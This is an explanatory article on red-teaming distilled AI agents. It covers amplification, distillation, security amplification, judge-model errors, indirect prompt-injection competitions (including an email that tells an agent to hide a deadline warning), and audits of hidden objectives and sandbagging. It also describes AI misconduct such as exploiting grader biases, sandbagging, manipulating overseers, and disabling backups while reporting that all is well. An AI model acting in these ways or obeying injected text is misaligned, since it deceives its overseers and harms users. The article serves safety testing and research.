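# Adversarial testing of distilled AI agents and what it can guarantee

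## How amplification and distillation produce the agent to be tested

Adversarial testing of a distilled AI agent is a search, before release, for inputs on which the agent behaves badly. The agent is a fast model that developers train to give the answers a slower, more careful system would give, because running the slow system for every user would cost too much. The slow system might be a person who consults many AI assistants, or a program that looks far ahead in a game. The care that went into the slow system and good scores on ordinary tests are both evidence that the fast model is safe to release, but neither settles the question because of how developers make the fast model.

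Making a slower, more capable decision-maker out of a model is *amplification*. Training a fast model to reproduce the behaviour of a slower or larger one is *distillation*; the model or system under imitation is the *teacher*, and the imitator is the *student*. The *overseer* is the person, model or amplified system that supplies or judges the behaviour the student learns. The *deployed agent* is the final model in the exact form in which it will run, tools and settings included. (Companies also speak of distillation when an outsider extracts the abilities of their models, the practice that OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) sets out to stop. The teachers and students below belong to the same developer.)

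### Two rounds of the cycle

Some work is too large for one person to do, or even to grade. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Their paper is the origin of the experimental work on iterated amplification, and it rests on a hope: a person who cannot do such a task may still be able to split it into parts and hand the parts to a model. The cycle runs like this:

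1. A person H receives a question and puts a series of smaller questions to the current model M.
2. H combines M's replies into an answer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the whole arrangement, H with access to M.
3. Developers collect many questions together with Amp(M)'s answers, and train M to predict the answer straight from the question.
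4. H goes back to work with the improved M. That makes Amp(M) better too, and the training continues.

One of the five puzzles in the 2018 experiments is small enough to follow by hand. It uses a permutation, a rule that sends each number in a list to a number in the same list, with no two sent to the same number. The task is to find where repeating the rule a certain number of times leads from a given number. H can look up a single step. To take more, H takes half the steps, rounded down, then the same number again, and adds one more if the total is odd.

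Suppose the rule sends 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 to 5, and H has to find where five steps from 1 lead. In the first round, M is untrained. H splits the five steps into two, two and one, asks M where two steps from 1 lead, and gets a random number, so Amp(M) fails. But H can answer two-step questions alone by looking up 1 to 3 and then 3 to 6. The developers train M on answers of that kind, over many different permutations. In the second round, H again asks where two steps from 1 lead, and M outputs 6. H then asks where two steps from 6 lead, and M outputs 7. H looks up the last step and gets 5, the correct answer. The developers now train M on five-step answers as well, and M soon produces them directly.

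Each round roughly doubles the reach: two and three steps first, then four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and 63 after five rounds. (The real experiments ran all the stages side by side, so the rounds blurred into one another.)

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary training on correct answers. Amplification learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly, and used about twice the computation per question. It called on H between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct examples. It needed so few calls because a second model learned to imitate how H split questions and took over most of that work. H was a hand-written algorithm rather than a person, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up messy real tasks this way.

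M's accuracy stayed below that of its teacher, Amp(M), throughout. Amp(M)'s accuracy fell slightly at each harder level, because it needs several correct replies from M to produce one correct answer. If M answers two-step questions correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, Amp(M) correctly answers a question that needs two such replies about 98% of the time.

M also doesn't inherit H's method. The splitting serves only to produce training data, and according to the 2018 paper, M may end up solving the task in a totally different way, using rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. A reviewer can read a transcript of H's subquestions line by line, but M's answer comes without one.

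In theory, the cycle's ideal end point is a vast tree of people consulting one another. Hubinger notes that reaching it would require a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, and so infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Real students therefore stop well short of it. In one version Hubinger analyses, Amp(M) also inspects M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour whenever the training target changes, using tools that include adversarial attacks.

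### The same loop in Go and chess

The best working example of the loop is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained from random play in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) drew the comparison before the experiments above. For a given board position, the program's neural network produces a probability for each possible move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of who will win. The program then amplifies these initial judgments by search. It follows promising lines of play about 1,600 times, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet explored much, and uses the network to evaluate each new position it reaches. The moves it visited most often get the highest probabilities in a new list, **π**, which usually contains much stronger choices than **p**.

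Distillation closes the loop. Once a game is over and its result *z* is known, training adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network's forecast approaches the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's initial preference matches the outcome of the search. The third discourages large weights θ (the adjustable numbers inside the network), with *c* setting how strongly. The improved network then guides the next search, making it stronger. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. The method depends on the search finding something the network had missed. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that a search that uses little compute and mostly repeats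 the network's initial preference gives the network little to learn.

The student network is much weaker without search. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while the network alone, playing its most probable move, reached 3,055. The network had still learned a great deal, since that rating is about level with the program that beat the European champion in 2015. But a 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about three games in four, and a gap of 2,130 points, taken literally, means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against its teacher, the same network with search. AlphaGo Zero played its matches with search, so a developer who shipped only the network to save time and money would be shipping a weaker player than the one in those matches.

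Unlike training on Go, amplification has no outside score, which matters for testing. A game of Go always has a winner, however badly both sides play, so training can be checked against that result. In amplification, what counts as a good answer depends only on how H splits questions and combines replies, so a tester who wants to know whether M did well must ask an overseer instead of counting wins.

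### Distillation in a language model of 2026

Language-model developers now use distillation to merge several models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes such a pipeline in detail. The company first trains separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, each by fine-tuning on examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. It then distils more than ten of these teachers into a single student. The student writes its own answers, and training pulls its probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word) towards those of the specialist. The quantity to minimise is

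L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

where π_θ is the student, π_Eᵢ the *i*-th specialist and wᵢ the weight that the developers give it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another and is zero when they agree.

The technique is called on-policy distillation because the student supplies the text. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists into one model. It explains that the technique is used because a student that studies only its teachers' text gets no correction in the situations its own mistakes lead it into.

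This differs greatly from the 2018 proposal, because no person splits up questions with the student's help. Each specialist leads mainly in its own field and was trained with rewards, which come from automatic checks where an answer is easy to verify and elsewhere from a model that grades against written criteria. DeepSeek's pipeline runs once, from specialists to student, while iterated amplification repeatedly builds a better teacher from the latest student. The ambition is also smaller. Solar's developers wanted only to match the teachers, so they deliberately gave up the chance of surpassing them. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) observes that the teachers are often trained from the same earlier saved model.

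An agent's safety behaviour can also be distilled from a teacher. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a student with two teachers: an agentic expert for reasoning and acting on tasks, and an alignment expert for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The type of task determines which teacher supervises. How much of the alignment expert's caution carries over to agentic work therefore depends on how tasks are divided between the teachers and how well the student generalises. A tester can't infer either from the teachers' own scores.

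### Distillation, pruning and quantization

*Compression* is any step that reduces the computing resources needed to run a model. Distillation is one kind. It trains a student on a teacher's behaviour, and the student may have a different size or design. DeepSeek uses it to replace many specialists with one student, which saves resources even if the student is as large as each specialist. *Pruning* removes weights from an existing model, usually those that seem to contribute least. *Quantization* keeps the weights but stores each with fewer bits. In the four-bit format DeepSeek uses for part of its model, a weight can take only the sizes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign and a scale factor that it shares with its neighbours. Ignoring the scale factor, a weight of 2.4 is rounded to 2.

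Developers often combine these steps. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling specialists in code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following into one 16-bit student, then compressing that student to lower precision and training it again to recover what was lost in rounding. DeepSeek rounds during training so that the model can adapt, and uses the real four-bit weights when the model generates text for reinforcement learning, to match its behaviour in deployment. The 16-bit student and its low-precision version are different models, so a test of one is only indirect evidence about the other.

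### Average-case and worst-case performance

Imitation training reduces a student's average error, which can be low even if the student occasionally does something disastrous. Suppose two students of the same teacher face a million possible requests, all equally common. Student A gives a slightly clumsier answer than the teacher on 10,000 of them and matches it on the rest. Student B matches the teacher on all but one request, where it deletes the user's files. If each departure from the teacher counts as one point, A's average error is 0.01 and B's is 0.000001, so B looks ten thousand times better. Even if the deletion counts as a thousand points, B's average error is only 0.001, a tenth of A's, although its worst error is far more harmful.

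Distillation minimises the expected loss E[ℓ(M(x), Amp(M)(x))] over questions x from some training distribution D, where ℓ is the penalty for differing from the teacher. Worst-case performance is the maximum harm over every input that the agent could receive. An input with probability *p* under D adds only *p* times its penalty to the expected loss, so an input that never occurs under D adds nothing. Training also cannot correct a mistake on an input that never appears in the training data. If the developers draw 100,000 training requests at random, there is about a 90% chance that B's fatal request is not among them.

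On-policy distillation partly narrows this gap, because the teacher corrects the answers the student itself produces during training. But the opening requests still come from the developers' collection, so the student gets no correction on requests missing from it.

An ordinary test set has the same blind spot, because it usually comes from the same source as the training data. DeepMind (2019) notes that, in machine learning generally, training on one set of data and testing on another reveals average-case performance, but robustness also requires acceptable behaviour in the worst case. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* sets out both requirements, a high average reward and behaviour that is always acceptable. Go programs achieve a very high average reward, but attackers have still found ways to beat them.

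After release, if student B receives ten million requests a day in the same mix as before, it deletes files about ten times daily. Anyone who learns which request causes the deletion can make it happen as often as they like. A *trigger* is the feature of an input that switches a model from acceptable to unacceptable behaviour. It may be a phrase, a date, a file name or some combination that nobody planned. A *red team* is a group of people or programs that look for inputs on which a system fails badly. It can try any input the deployed agent might receive, however rare, and it needs only one success to show that student B can fail badly.

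## Why the deployed agent must be attacked as well as its overseer

A red team has limited time to divide between two main targets, the overseer and the deployed agent. A flaw in the overseer may spoil every student it teaches, which is a reason to favor that target, but a sound overseer doesn't guarantee a sound student. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, the researcher splits the task of making very capable AI safe into two parts, a division he credits to Christiano. The first is oversight, which is hard because people often can't tell whether an action was good and so struggle to provide a useful training signal. The second is keeping catastrophes to a minimum. A better overseer improves the training signal, but student B deleted files even though its teacher was good.

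### Where vulnerabilities come from

A vulnerability in a distilled agent can come from the overseer, the learning process or the limits of the model, and each source needs a different remedy.

Human judgement fails badly on some inputs. Trickery, threats or a bug in the software that collects a person's answers can lead to a terrible decision, and a student that imitates people well will reproduce it. If a forged email that appears to come from the IT department persuades H to reveal a password, a good student learns to reveal passwords when it receives such emails. More training on H's answers won't help, because the student has already learned what H taught, so the developers have to improve the overseer.

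Learning can give the agent flaws that its overseer never had, such as student B's file deletion. Developers can penalise unacceptable behaviour in the training objective, but that too works only on average. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that such a penalty guarantees nothing once the inputs after release differ from those in training. A model that plans internally may also pursue a different objective from the one its training rewarded.

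Even perfect training would leave other flaws. Suppose the safe response to a contract depends on comparing a clause on page 2 with another on page 290. A team of careful readers can do that, but a small model that answers in a single pass may be unable to do it reliably, whatever its weights. More training examples won't fix this, so the developers must use a larger model or keep such contracts away from the small one.

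### Security amplification

In 2016 Christiano proposed *security amplification* to remove the flaws that come from people. He measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly. If the search would take longer than any attacker has, nobody will encounter a bad input in practice, even though some exist.

Adding more people doesn't achieve this. Christiano imagines that one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to cause destruction. Several copies of him could guard against that by checking one another, because they are unlikely to have the urge on the same day. He calls this *reliability amplification*, which means combining several decision-makers so that chance failures become rarer. But a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will persuade the others too.

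Each round of security amplification therefore has to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack. If the first system takes *d* tries to defeat and each round multiplies the difficulty by *r*, the system after *n* rounds takes *d* × *rⁿ* tries. Distillation between rounds keeps the compute required from growing exponentially too. The first system must already be fairly secure, because there is little security to amplify if random inputs often cause failures.

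Christiano hoped to get the multiplication by breaking questions into simpler ones. He defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person, asked to pick questions at random, would come up with Q. With logarithms to base 2, a one-in-a-million question has a complexity of about 20 bits. Now take the simplest question that can defeat an individual. If a group can split every question of that complexity or more into simpler pieces, none of its members ever sees a question complex enough to be an attack. An attacker needs a more complex question to defeat the group, and a group made of such groups is harder still to defeat.

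A piece counts as simpler only if it leaves out enough of the original question. "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu, and the worker who receives it can't tell which. Christiano estimates that if a question splits into 16 pieces, each piece must leave out about five bits, so someone who sees one piece should have at most a 1-in-32 chance of guessing the whole question. He expected a better definition of complexity to replace this one.

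### Meta-execution and the magic phrase

He suggested doing the splitting by *meta-execution*, a procedure in which no worker sees the whole input or follows the whole line of reasoning. Each worker handles a small part and can question the workers who hold the other parts.

Suppose a person fails badly when they read the phrase "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows this, so nobody can filter the phrase out. Under meta-execution, one worker receives only a reference to the message as a list of characters and arranges for others to split it into words. Each word goes to a worker who can answer questions about it. Another worker learns that the message means someone is not doing a certain activity, but not which activity. Together they work out what the message means without any of them reading the whole message.

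The workers might still say the phrase by accident as they talk among themselves. Christiano suggests that they vary their wording at random, so that an outsider can't easily steer them towards a particular unusual phrase. The attacker can no longer just send the phrase and has to engineer a situation in which the workers are likely to say it. This protects only against unusual phrases. If the fatal words were "one more", the workers would soon use them, and the starting system would be too insecure to save.

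Meta-execution may help less against an argument that is persuasive but wrong, because somebody has to judge the argument. The workers can judge it step by step, and then judge whether those steps should have convinced them. But an attacker might find an argument that is convincing at every level, and further rounds would never make the system harder to defeat than finding that argument. Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example, and wasn't sure that an argument that survived this much scrutiny should count as a vulnerability.

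The method also makes the system less capable. Good translators can't fully explain how they translate, so their skill doesn't divide into small tasks. If no worker may read a whole sentence, translations get worse, and after enough rounds the system may have to fall back on a dictionary. Christiano was willing to accept this loss if the system could learn to consult outside experts safely.

He later added a note to the proposal saying that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution can't work on its own.

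Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He awarded $3,000 to a commenter, eric_langlois, who argued that a system made of secure workers can still be insecure. A system flexible enough to answer general questions can probably carry out any computation if it receives the right input. An attacker could write a message that acts as a program, while each worker sees only a harmless step. Ordinary software suffers from a similar attack, return-oriented programming, in which an intruder strings together fragments of code that the program already contains instead of adding new code. William Saunders added that workers who see so little would also find it harder to notice the attack. Splitting up the input may therefore protect each worker while making the group less safe.

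### What hardening the overseer leaves in the agent

Even if security amplification worked perfectly, it would remove only the vulnerabilities that came from the human. Christiano acknowledges that flaws from the learning process and limits on the model's ability to represent a secure policy (a rule for choosing actions) need separate solutions. At best, his method produces agents as secure as the learning algorithm that trains them.

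Suppose, for example, that attackers try inputs at random and find a flaw in the original overseer about once in 1,000 tries. Five rounds of security amplification each make that flaw ten times harder to find, so finding it now takes about 100 million tries. The final distillation then adds an unrelated flaw that turns up once in 10,000 tries. An attacker needs only one flaw, so breaking the agent takes about 10,000 tries.

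Another five rounds of hardening the overseer would raise the average number of tries needed to defeat the agent only from 9,999 to 10,000, even though the overseer's flaw would then take 10 trillion tries to find. The first two rounds raised that average from 909 to 9,091. Once the overseer is clearly more secure than the student, further effort should go into the student.

Testing only the overseer would miss the agent's flaws. A million tries against the hardened overseer have a 99% chance of producing no failures, while a million against the agent would produce about a hundred. Every distillation can add flaws like these, and no amplification follows the last distillation.

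### Why the overseer still needs attacking

The overseer is still worth attacking. H helps produce the training data in every round, so a flaw in H's judgement can reach each new generation of students. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, discusses this danger in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It is more concerned about flaws in "helper" models, which train or check a main model, than about flaws in the main model itself, because flaws in the helpers can affect what the main model learns to pursue.

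The danger depends on the kind of training. If a helper scores the main model's answers and training rewards high scores, then training also rewards exploiting the helper's mistakes. FAR.AI's subjective ratings put the risk as high for this kind of training, medium for amplification with imitation, and low to medium for plain imitation. A student that only imitates gains nothing by fooling its teacher. In amplification, a model consults copies of itself, so it has reason to avoid questions they would handle badly. But it may also know its own weaknesses well, and a single corrupted answer could spread through the tree of questions.

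Wei Dai, who won the largest share of Christiano's prize, pointed out that training can teach an agent to exploit an overseer's flaws without the agent intending to. A model's thoughts about an unrelated subject may happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation and earn a high score, and training then makes the model more likely to think that way again. For example, if a grader trusts any legal answer that cites a statute by number, training will make the model cite more statute numbers, real or invented. The model has no plan to deceive the grader, so an inspector who looked inside it for one would find nothing.

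One remedy Dai and Christiano discussed is to limit how far reinforcement learning can move a student from its first imitation of the overseer, so that training is less likely to reach strange answers with undeserved high scores. Christiano thought such limits would be tricky but might help. He was more concerned that developers have to fix the overseer's vulnerabilities anyway, because a competitive agent needs to search many possible actions for the one with the highest rating, even after release, and amplification itself involves a lot of search.

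Dai replied that a search is probably safer when the overseer runs it than when it happens through training. The overseer knows the situation at hand, so it can avoid generating candidates likely to set off a flaw, and can decide how many to test. People designing a training process must choose safeguards in advance and apply them to every situation. Christiano mostly hoped that security amplification would solve the problem. Dai worried that meta-execution would add new flaws, because splitting a task into parts is much like programming, and programmers make mistakes.

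They disagreed about which search is more dangerous, but in both cases the overseer has to judge answers that a search has selected for their high ratings. Ordinary questions are a weak test of how well it does this. A red team should look for bad answers that the overseer rates highly, as well as questions that it answers badly.

Human feedback can repair the damage from a weak grader where people can recognise the bad answers. When a model starts to exploit the grader, people mark those answers down and the grader improves, so a weak grader needs extra feedback but does little lasting harm. We can rely on this less for the work that amplification is meant for, because that work is too large for one person to grade.

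People can also create the problem through how they choose among answers. In Stuart Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), H asks several copies of a model for a plan and stops as soon as one looks good. Distillation then favours whatever gets H's approval fastest. Armstrong argues that a few more rounds could produce models that are extremely good at manipulating H, even if the copies never collude. By then, the models H would use to detect manipulation would be corrupt too. Armstrong presents no experiment, but the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests testing the overseer in early rounds, while its tools are still trustworthy.

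Christiano thought directly testing a human overseer was feasible. Someone who thinks up a question every 30 seconds, full time, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. They could go faster by writing procedures that each generate many questions, and he guessed that choosing questions somewhat deliberately would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. His intuition was that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer, but he no longer felt safe at 10³⁰ questions.

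### How errors multiply across rounds

Because amplification needs several correct replies for each answer, small error rates can grow from round to round. If each of ten decisions has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and any one mistake spoils the result, the result is wrong 9.6% of the time. If a student fails at that same rate and the next round again combines ten decisions, the result is wrong 63% of the time. After a third round it is almost always wrong.

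The proposed solution is reliability amplification, in which three copies of the model discuss a decision, each propose an action, and then vote. If two sound copies can always recognise and outvote a bad one, the group fails only when at least two copies go wrong together. A 1% failure rate then drops to about 0.03%, and combining ten such decisions raises it to about 0.3%. But voting doesn't help if the copies can't recognise a good answer, as when a hundred answers look equally good and one of them is disastrous.

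Voting also fails to remove an error that every copy shares. Another entrant in Christiano's competition centred an objection to the whole method on this problem. The vote will probably remove an error that a sound agent can recognise, but a small hidden error passes into the thousands of copies that work on the next round and appears there in many different forms. The next student learns from all of them. In later rounds the copies vote by standards that have already shifted, so they keep the student close to the previous generation rather than to the original human.

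A further commenter considered a chain of models in which each must recognise questions it can't safely answer and pass them down to an earlier model. If the model at level *i* wrongly trusts itself with probability *pᵢ*, the chance of getting through *n* levels without such a mistake is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

With a constant 1% error rate at each level, the chance that no level errs is about 90% for ten levels and 37% for a hundred. For that chance to stay above some fixed positive value however long the chain gets, the error rates must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

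Christiano replied that amplification mainly breaks questions into simpler pieces rather than handing them whole to a weaker model. He also thought that a wrong guess does little harm if the agent treats it as provisional and does nothing irreversible. But he accepted that each round changes the questions the system receives, so developers need a guarantee about inputs they can't yet sample. He wrote that training a model that never makes an irreversible mistake might be "the diciest part of the scheme".

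Capability amplification trains imperfect imitations of people, assembles them into groups and then trains imperfect imitations of the groups. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for reasons to believe that the original people's good character would survive these steps. A group of good workers may still serve a bad purpose, because workers who don't understand the calculation they are jointly carrying out can't tell what purpose it serves.

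Christiano agreed that the imitations would be imperfect. He relied on an overseer with insight into the agent's thinking, and on separate techniques, including adversarial training, to improve the agent's worst-case behaviour. He told Yudkowsky that if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. His plan therefore requires attacking the agent even if the overseer is good.

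How quickly errors grow in practice depends on the task. They stayed small in the 2018 puzzles, where every subquestion had a definite correct answer, but safety judgements are less clear-cut. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers developers who use one generation of AI agents to do safety research on the next. An overly optimistic assessment could lead them to deploy a misaligned agent, whose research would then feed into the assessment of its successor. Before relying on a new agent for this work, developers also have to estimate whether they can judge its research well enough.

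When testers find a failure in the agent, they can give the overseer the same input. If the overseer fails too, the agent probably inherited the flaw, and new students are likely to learn it until someone corrects the overseer. If the overseer handles the input correctly, the cause probably lies in the learning process or the limits of the model. The table shows what testers can learn from each target at each stage.

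| Target | Attack during training | Attack after release |
|---|---|---|
| The person or model that judges answers | Errors that the student would copy or exploit, while developers can still correct them before the next round | Errors that the released agent may already have learned and that its successors could learn next |
| The amplified overseer | Badly split questions, wrong answers that spread through the tree, and attacks that no single worker notices | Flaws in the teacher of the next generation, but not those that distillation added to the released agent |
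| The student, later the deployed agent | Flaws that the latest distillation added, and whether more training removes them | Failures of any origin in the exact system people use, though users or attackers may find them first |

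## Designing the red team: what counts as failure, what testers see and how they search

A red team needs a rule for what counts as success. Without one, testers may spend weeks collecting clumsy answers that do little harm, and developers can dismiss a serious failure as something nobody was looking for.

### Defining failure

Christiano proposed such a rule in 2016 under the name *learning with catastrophes*. Each run of the agent produces a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. A judge, who may be a person, reads the transcript and decides whether it shows a catastrophe, meaning behaviour so bad that a single instance is unacceptable. Behaviour counts as a catastrophe only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that we could fairly expect it to cope with them. For example, wiring a company's savings to a stranger because of a forged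 invoice counts, but it may not count if every source the agent can consult indicates that the payment is genuine, because a careful person would have paid too.

Testers judge the agent by the record of what it did, so a lucky outcome doesn't change the verdict. An agent that deletes a folder without permission has failed even if someone happens to have a backup.

During training, developers can submit any transcript to the judge, including invented ones, but after release the agent can't wait for a verdict before it acts, partly because of the cost. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of developers who can pay people to examine tens of thousands of outputs closely, but not hundreds of millions.

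Christiano also separates malign failures from benign ones. In a benign failure, the agent handles something unfamiliar badly, such as garbling a file in a format it has never seen. In a malign failure, it stays competent but works towards the wrong goal, such as by switching off a backup system and then reporting that all is well. He concentrated on malign failures because he thought eliminating every benign one was neither necessary nor possible. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* similarly counts an honest mistake as acceptable behaviour.

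Christiano's distinction can be hard to draw. A system that guesses slightly wrong about what people want, and then searches hard for the plan that best fits its guess, may competently do harm. And an agent that reveals a password out of confusion can do as much damage as one that reveals it on purpose. A red team deciding whether to release an agent should therefore count failures by the damage they could do, and use Christiano's distinction afterwards, when developers look for the cause.

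### Errors in the judge

Large campaigns produce more transcripts than people can read, so a language model usually judges them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judge models on answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, comparing the judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. They would probably do better on ordinary answers, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful. That left out the many plain refusals that are easy to classify.

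False alarms build up when an attack makes many attempts. One of the five attacks can try the same request 10,000 times. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, that attack would almost certainly record a "success" even against a model that never gives a harmful answer. The researchers suggest multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. If the reported rate is 40% and the precision is 50%, the corrected rate is 20%.

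Changing the judge can reverse which model looks more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a judge with fixed rules. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Before a release, missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms, and correcting for the judge's precision doesn't reveal them. If a judge misses 30% of real failures and a campaign provokes only one, there is a 30% chance that the developers will never learn of it. People should therefore read a random sample of the transcripts the judge passed. It also helps to treat doubtful cases as failures, as Ziegler and colleagues did in training when a human labeller answered "Unsure".

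Ordinary software can do part of the judging when the system under test is an agent, because it can check whether a tool call happened. In most of the tests in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a program checked for the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply on whether it hid the attack from the user.

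### Freezing the agent and listing its inputs

Before testing starts, developers should freeze the agent's compressed weights, standing instructions, tools and permissions, any filters, and the settings that control how random its answers are. A change to any of these can change which attacks work. If developers give the agent access to email after the tests, for example, the tests did not cover the version they release.

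The testers then list every route by which hostile input could reach it.

| Route | Example of hostile input | What the test should include |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A request that disguises its purpose | Long conversations as well as single requests |
| Documents and web pages | An instruction hidden in an email that the agent summarises | Text that a human reader would probably overlook |
| Tool results | A product review that contains orders to the agent | The real tools, or close simulations of them |
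| Memory | A false note that the agent saves and acts on weeks later | Several sessions that share one memory |
| Other agents | A bad instruction from an assistant that an attacker has already fooled | All the agents running together |

An *indirect prompt injection* is an attack that arrives through outside material. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition with 44 simulated deployments, whose organisers encouraged both direct and indirect attacks.

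Dziemian and colleagues ran a later competition for indirect attacks alone. In one of its 41 scenarios, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a marketing email contains text telling the agent to mark a deadline warning as read and omit it. If the attack works, the user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the lowest rate, an attacker would need only about 200 attempts on average to succeed.

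The total number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack could count again, which weakens this evidence. Participants knew more than most real attackers would, including the earlier conversation and the exact action they had to cause, but they had only one turn to cause it, so the competition didn't test attacks that build up over several turns.

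### What testers can see

Some testers can only send inputs and read the replies, much as an outside attacker would. Others can also read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it works. Testers with the fullest access have the weights, which let them retrain the model, and the developers' training data.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues compared teams with different levels of access to a model. They trained the model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from grading models by exploiting their known biases. Four teams then investigated it without knowing the objective. The three teams with the weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send inputs and read replies, failed. Access seemed to help, but this comparison can't separate the value of the weights from the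 value of the data.

The task is harder when some of the models are harmless. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group trained five models. Two were sandbagging, or hiding their ability on certain tests, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second group spent 160 hours of work studying outputs and activations but classified only one model correctly, while random guessing would have got two or three right on average. The group missed one of the sandbagging models and flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging.

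The investigators then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer was enough to bring out a sandbagging model's full ability. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the investigators still classified only two of the five correctly. One group of investigators and five models are too few to establish a reliable detection rate. The experiment does show that developers may be able to remove a hidden weakness even if they can't tell which models had it.

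In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested many more cases. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a particular country. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. With an extra model that generated many varied prompts, this rose to 51.6–58.0%, depending on the technique. Tools that used the model's internals did less well, and one meant to push the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%.

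Success also depended on how the model had learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less on models trained on another model's demonstrations. Training on demonstrations is a form of distillation, so hidden behaviour in a distilled agent may be among the harder kinds to find.

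More information doesn't help testers who can't interpret it. The *AuditBench* investigator sometimes got useful evidence from a tool but failed to reach the right guess. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that auditors who saw only outputs did better when a model mentioned its planted bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). Testers don't get that clue from a fast student that answers without writing out its reasoning.

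Developers have full access to their own agents, so they should still give it to their testers. A second team that sees only outputs can then show how much an outsider could find.

### Ways to search

Human testers can notice odd behaviour and follow it up. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) notes that people discovered several effective tactics, such as spreading an attack over many turns, that automated methods hadn't produced. But people often miss unnatural inputs that programs can find.

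Language models can write far more tests. *Diverse and Efficient Red-Teaming for LLM Agents via Distilled Structured Reasoning* uses a description of an agent to generate test cases that vary in the kind of harm, the sequence of tool calls and the source of the danger. It then revises each attack based on what the agent did. Its method for generating the first cases covered 2 to 2.5 times as many kinds of harm and tool sequences.

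Testers who have the model's weights can use gradient search. A program calculates how small changes to the input would affect some number, such as the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing, and keeps the changes that raise it. The resulting input may look like gibberish and still work. The method's weakness is that the number can rise without the model doing anything harmful. For example, a search that maximises a judge's score may find inputs that only fool the judge.

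A fourth way is to stage a situation in a simulated workplace and watch whether the agent misbehaves when given the chance. The results depend heavily on which situations the testers choose. One of the *AuditBench* tools ran 106 scripted scenarios, many of them about opportunities for sabotage. With the transcripts, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 using chat alone. A red team that relies on one kind of search will miss failures that another kind would have found easily.

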